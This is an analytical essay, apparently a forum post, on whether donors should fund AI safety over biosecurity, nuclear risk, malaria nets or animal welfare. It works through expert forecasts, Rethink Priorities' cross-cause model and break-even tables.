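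But the experts didn't agree on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as large, separate risks. If a terrorist group uses AI to design a pathogen, the result is both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic.

This matters for deciding what to fund. Suppose three of AI's ten points come from pathogens designed with AI, and two of the other five come from pandemics without it. Vaccines and protective equipment could help against five of the 15 points, and research on keeping AI systems under control could help against at most seven. The two kinds of work would therefore address risks of similar size, but someone who credited the control research with all ten AI points and biosecurity with only two would conclude that AI is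 five times as big a problem.

### The largest risk and the next dollar

Even a correct ranking of risks isn't enough to decide where to give. Ord thinks AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. Even if he is right, biosecurity is the better buy if a dollar removes more than three times as large a share of pathogen risk as it would of AI risk. If the superforecasters' extinction estimates are right, the share would have to be more than 38 times as large.

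On Ord's figures, biosecurity could be a better use of money than AI safety. Companies already know how to make protective equipment and governments know how to stockpile it, while nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. If $1 billion would remove 0.1% of the risk from AI, spending the same sum on biosecurity would do more good if it removed more than 0.3% of the risk from engineered pathogens. Giving more weight to future generations doesn't favor AI, because it raises the value of preventing either kind of existential catastrophe by the same factor.

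The participants made a similar distinction. Before and after the tournament, the organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything on these risks yet. In the later survey, the superforecasters gave nuclear war the most and AI the second most. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI should receive less than nuclear war in total but was more underfunded at the time.

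### How crowded the fields are

That was in 2022, when a few hundred people worked on catastrophic risks from AI. A few thousand do now, and some funders already give AI most of their money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, gave 86% of its money to AI and 7% to biosecurity in 2025.

If returns diminish logarithmically and the same proportional increase in funding removes the same share of either risk, the field as a whole should divide its money in proportion to the risks. A 12 to 1 split would then be right if the risk from AI were 12 times the risk from pandemics. That ratio is higher than Ord's and lower than the superforecasters'. A single funder may have good reasons to choose a different split, for example if others already pay for biosecurity. Total spending is harder to compare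 than one fund's grants, because governments do much of the work on pandemics and nuclear weapons and rarely label it as preventing an existential catastrophe.

As AI safety funding grows, each additional dollar reduces risk by less. The table starts from the earlier example, in which $1 billion removes 0.1% of the risk, and assumes logarithmic returns. The break-even probability is for a donor who counts only living people and could otherwise save a life for $5,000 by buying malaria nets.

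| Funding for AI safety, compared with today | Share of the risk the next $1 billion removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Twice as much | 0.05% | 5% |
| Five times as much | 0.02% | 12.5% |
| Ten times as much | 0.01% | 25% |

A donor who puts the risk at 5% should stop preferring AI to bed nets once funding has doubled, and one who puts it at 20% should stop once funding has grown eightfold. Both should keep preferring AI for longer if the risk also rose or if research became more productive, perhaps because AI systems did more of it.

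In memos for the February 2026 summit of AI safety leaders, participants broadly agreed that a shortage of talent holds the field back more than a shortage of funding. If they are right, AI could be the best cause for an experienced manager who can start an organisation, but only a middling one for a donor who can't find anyone to hire.

The value of a dollar in global health has changed as well. Cuts in foreign aid have left some good programmes without money, and GiveWell (2026) has directed about $50 million to them so far this year. It has also lowered the cost-effectiveness it requires of a programme, to six times its benchmark as of May 2026, so it can now fund programmes that do less good per dollar. For illustration, if the last programme funded does a fifth less good per dollar than before, the cost of saving a life there rises from $5,000 to $6,250, and the break-even probability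 for AI falls from 2.5% to 2%.

### How Rethink Priorities compares causes

The research organisation Rethink Priorities, whose calculator supplied some of the earlier guesses about risk reduction, has made the most ambitious attempt to put all these causes on one scale. In May 2026 it launched a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, the organisation's chief executive, Davis, argues that scale, tractability and neglectedness are reasonable starting points but too rough for dividing money, because a cause can do well on all three and still contain projects that achieve nothing or do harm.

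Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes four steps:

1. Researchers simulate each charitable fund's effects thousands or millions of times. This gives a range of possible results in the fund's own units, such as years of human life or years of suffering by chickens.
2. They define several worldviews. Each is a set of answers to questions such as how much animals matter, how much the far future counts and how to treat risk. They also decide how much confidence to place in each worldview.
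3. They score every fund under every worldview. For each kind of effect, they multiply the benefit in each of six time periods by the weight that the worldview gives to that period, add up the results, and multiply by the moral weight of that kind of effect.
4. They divide the budget in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives money. The worldviews disagree about where each step should go, so the researchers use several methods of compromise and average the results.

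Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives examples based on data from March 2026. In one, the donor cares only about humans, gives some weight to the far future and maximises expected value. For this donor, the lives that GiveWell's fund saves are worth about 12,900 units, and its effects on illness and income bring the total to 20,024. The biosecurity fund scores 1.12 × 10³¹, because preventing extinction would preserve all future generations.

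The middle column below gives this donor's scores. The right-hand column gives scores for a donor who differs only in how they treat the most optimistic simulations.

| Fund | Maximises expected value | Distrusts the most optimistic results |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

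The donor who maximises expected value gives the first $10 million to biosecurity. With $100 million, the donor gives $60 million to biosecurity and $40 million to reducing the risk from nuclear weapons, because of diminishing returns. AI receives nothing in these or any of the other examples, including one that adds people who care about animals.

The AI fund scores only a tenth as much as the other two catastrophic-risk funds, a surprising result for anyone who thinks that caring about the far future means prioritizing AI. Rethink Priorities warns that nobody knows how to divide the total extinction risk among AI, biology and nuclear weapons, or how much particular projects reduce each risk, and that small changes in the division can redirect a lot of money. A tenfold gap is also small compared with the range of published guesses about what AI safety money achieves. If AI grants were ten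 times as effective as Rethink Priorities assumed, the three funds would score about equally.

### What reverses the model's ranking

Changing the attitude to risk has the largest effect. The sceptical donor gives full weight to results up to the 97.5th percentile and rapidly less to results above that, falling to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. This alone moves the whole $10 million from biosecurity to GiveWell.

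To see why, suppose a project has a 2% chance of doing 100 units of good, a 1% chance of doing 50 units of harm, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 units. If a donor ignores the best 2% of results, only the possible harm remains, and the expected value falls to −0.5 units. GiveWell's score hardly changes because its results vary much less.

Treating good news this way is debatable, because a donor who ignores the best results but counts the worst in full will turn down many projects that do good on average. But the sceptic may be right to doubt the simulations, since their most extreme results depend on multiplying several uncertain guesses about the far future.

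How a donor compromises between views can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a donor with $10 million has 80% confidence in the sceptical view and 20% in expected value. If the donor splits the money in proportion to confidence, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores, weighted by confidence, and funds only the highest scorer, biosecurity gets all $10 million, because its score under expected value is large enough to give it the higher average even at 20% weight.

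AI does much worse under averaging. The AI fund's loss under the sceptical view is about 25 times its gain under the other view, so its average score turns negative once the donor has more than about 4% confidence in the sceptical view. Biosecurity's average score stays positive until that confidence passes 95%. Rethink Priorities prefers methods that treat worldviews like delegates negotiating over a budget, partly to prevent one extreme view from determining the whole budget.

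For a donor who maximises expected value, giving the far future any real weight makes the catastrophic-risk funds dominate. The example gives the period after 500 years a weight of 0.1, but even at a weight of one in a billion billion, the biosecurity fund would score billions of times as much as GiveWell. Much of that value depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which the researchers largely assume. To keep far-future effects from determining the whole result, they gave 30% of their confidence to worldviews that ignore effects more than 100 years away.

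Expecting AI to transform the world has a surprisingly small effect on AI's funding. In comments on the fund's launch, Rethink Priorities staff explained that they had cut the value of all work outside AI by 40%, since AI might make it pointless. Davis chose the figure after informally asking several people, and found that raising it to 90% would not give AI much more. The example scores help explain this, since a 90% cut lowers biosecurity's score to 1.12 × 10³⁰, still slightly above AI's. The current version of the model lets users choose a different adjustment for each fund, which makes sense because protective equipment may become more useful in a world with advanced AI.

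Animal welfare is another serious rival. According to a commenter on the launch, it received 46% of the recommended split. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives three reasons in its favour: the number of animals is vast, some campaigns help very many of them cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than a reduction in the chance of catastrophe. The same page argues against putting all the money into AI, because many AI projects are speculative, other programmes help people now, and even slight aversion to risk favours spreading the money.

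Another commenter said the researchers' backgrounds were mostly in animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and worried that this could influence hundreds of small judgements. Davis replied that this described the team inaccurately, and that critics could check the published inputs and point to any that looked biased. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from organisations whose funds it recommends. It was still preparing its detailed sensitivity analysis, so outsiders had to vary the inputs themselves to find out which mattered most.

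### How 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving rank AI

80,000 Hours still puts AI first. In a February 2026 article by Qureshi, it called the challenges from advanced AI "the most pressing problems facing humanity today", citing their scale, urgency and the shortage of people working on them. Qureshi adds that commercial incentives don't necessarily favour work on the most serious risks. She also expects AI to make other dangers worse, because automated research could produce new weapons faster than people can develop defences.

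These are good reasons to expect AI to rank highly. But 80,000 Hours ranks a cluster of problems that includes AI-designed pathogens, so its top priority is partly biosecurity. It also compares the number of people working on AI with the much larger number working on climate change. A closer test would be whether one more person could do more in AI than in pandemic prevention, which is also a small field.

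Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long treated AI as a priority, but it also has funds for other purposes, including economic growth. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, published under the old name, says the organisation funds work where it thinks its money will help most, and that this has included AI risk since its early grants. The staff say there is no "institutional view" on AI, because they and their grantees often disagree. Funding other causes is consistent with AI being the best use of the organisation's first dollar, since a large funder can exhaust the best grants in one field and then do more good elsewhere. Someone giving $1,000 would not exhaust those grants, so they don't have this reason to split their donation.

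### Changing one input at a time

A simpler calculation makes it easier to see what the ranking depends on. In the base case, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, spending $1 billion removes 0.1% of that risk, a catastrophe kills everyone alive, and future generations don't count. The AI programme then saves 400,000 lives on average, twice as many as the 200,000 saved by spending the same amount on malaria nets at $5,000 a life.

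Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone. The last two rows replace malaria nets with a different alternative.

| Input | Range | Value of AI compared with the alternative | AI loses if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.1% to 20% | 0.04 to 8 times | below 2.5% |
| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | 0.04% to 1.3% | 0.8 to 26 times | below 0.05% |
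| Chance that the catastrophe kills everyone rather than disempowering them | 25% to 100% | 0.5 to 2 times | below 50% |
| Value at stake, in generations | 1 to 105 | 2 to 210 times | below 0.5 |
| Price of saving a life with nets | $3,500 to $5,500 | 1.4 to 2.2 times | below $2,500 |
| Value of helping one hen (cage-free campaigns) | an hour to a day of human life | 9 to 0.4 times | above 9 hours |
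| Share of pathogen risk that $1 billion removes (biosecurity) | 0.1% to 1% | 3 to 0.3 times | above 0.3% |

The low figure for the share removed, 0.04%, allows for a 30% chance that the programme does harm, and the high figure is Hazem's. The figure of 105 generations assumes a 10% chance that existential risk falls sharply after this century. The biosecurity row uses Ord's estimate that AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pathogens.

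Five inputs can reverse the ranking within these ranges. Neither the price of malaria nets nor giving more weight to the future can do so. Giving more weight to the future only strengthens the case for prioritizing AI, unless the future will be bad on balance.

The row for hens comes from an estimate in the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross cause fund our first distribution round*. A researcher there estimated that cage-free campaigns help about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29, after adjusting two charity estimates and roughly guessing how much returns had fallen. At that rate, $1 billion helps 10 billion hens. If each person would lose an average of 25 years of life in an AI catastrophe, the AI programme saves 400,000 × 25 = 10 million years of life. The two programmes do equal good if helping one hen is worth a thousandth of a year of human life, or about nine hours.

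People would disagree about whether a hen's freedom from a cage is worth that much. Across the range of 3.6 to 29 hens per dollar, the break-even value varies only from three hours to one day, so this moral judgement matters more than the estimate of what the campaigns achieve. One commenter also argues that the campaigns change how much land is used to grow feed, and that the effect on soil insects could outweigh the benefit to hens. The researchers leave out such effects because they don't know the size or direction.

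### Changing the probability and the share removed together

The two most disputed inputs are the probability of catastrophe and the share of that risk that spending would remove. The figures below show the value of spending on AI risk relative to spending on malaria nets for different combinations of the two, counting only people alive today. A figure above 1 means AI is the better buy.

| Probability of catastrophe | $1 billion removes 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
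|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 40 | 80 |

For a donor who accepts a probability of 0.1%, nets are the better choice in every column. At 20%, AI is the better choice in every column except the first. At 1% or 5%, which cover many of the published estimates, the choice depends on what the donor thinks the money would achieve.

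Someone's views on the two inputs may also be connected. People often think AI is very dangerous because they think controlling it is very hard, which is also a reason to expect less from research. A pessimist who combines 20% with 0.01% gets 0.8 and should buy nets, while a moderate who combines 5% with 0.1% gets 2 and should fund AI safety, even though the moderate thinks catastrophe is only a quarter as likely. Combining one person's high probability with another's optimistic guess about research can produce a figure that neither would accept.

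Counting 105 generations multiplies every entry by 105. The only entry still below 1 is then the one for a 0.1% risk and a 0.01% reduction, at about 0.4. For a donor who counts those generations, nets are no longer competitive on expected value, and the harder comparison is with biosecurity. Counting future generations multiplies the value of AI and biosecurity work equally, so the donor still has to work out which programme removes more existential risk per dollar.

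### "AI first" does not mean alignment research first

AI safety leaders mostly want extra resources to go to work other than technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, though people often assume that this research should get the next dollar if AI is the top priority. The February 2026 survey asked the leaders to choose, from 14 kinds of work, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered.

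Since the question was about additional resources, the leaders may think technical research already gets a fair share, or that it can't absorb many more people quickly. One respondent thought most AI safety fellowships serve as internship programmes for the AI companies, and wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could lead new organisations.

The difference can decide whether AI beats the alternative. Suppose the risk is 5%, and another $1 billion would remove 0.04% of that risk if spent on technical research and 0.2% if spent on policy. The policy work would save four times as many lives as the same money spent on malaria nets, while the technical research would save 20% fewer lives than the nets. If the two figures were swapped, the donor should fund the research instead.
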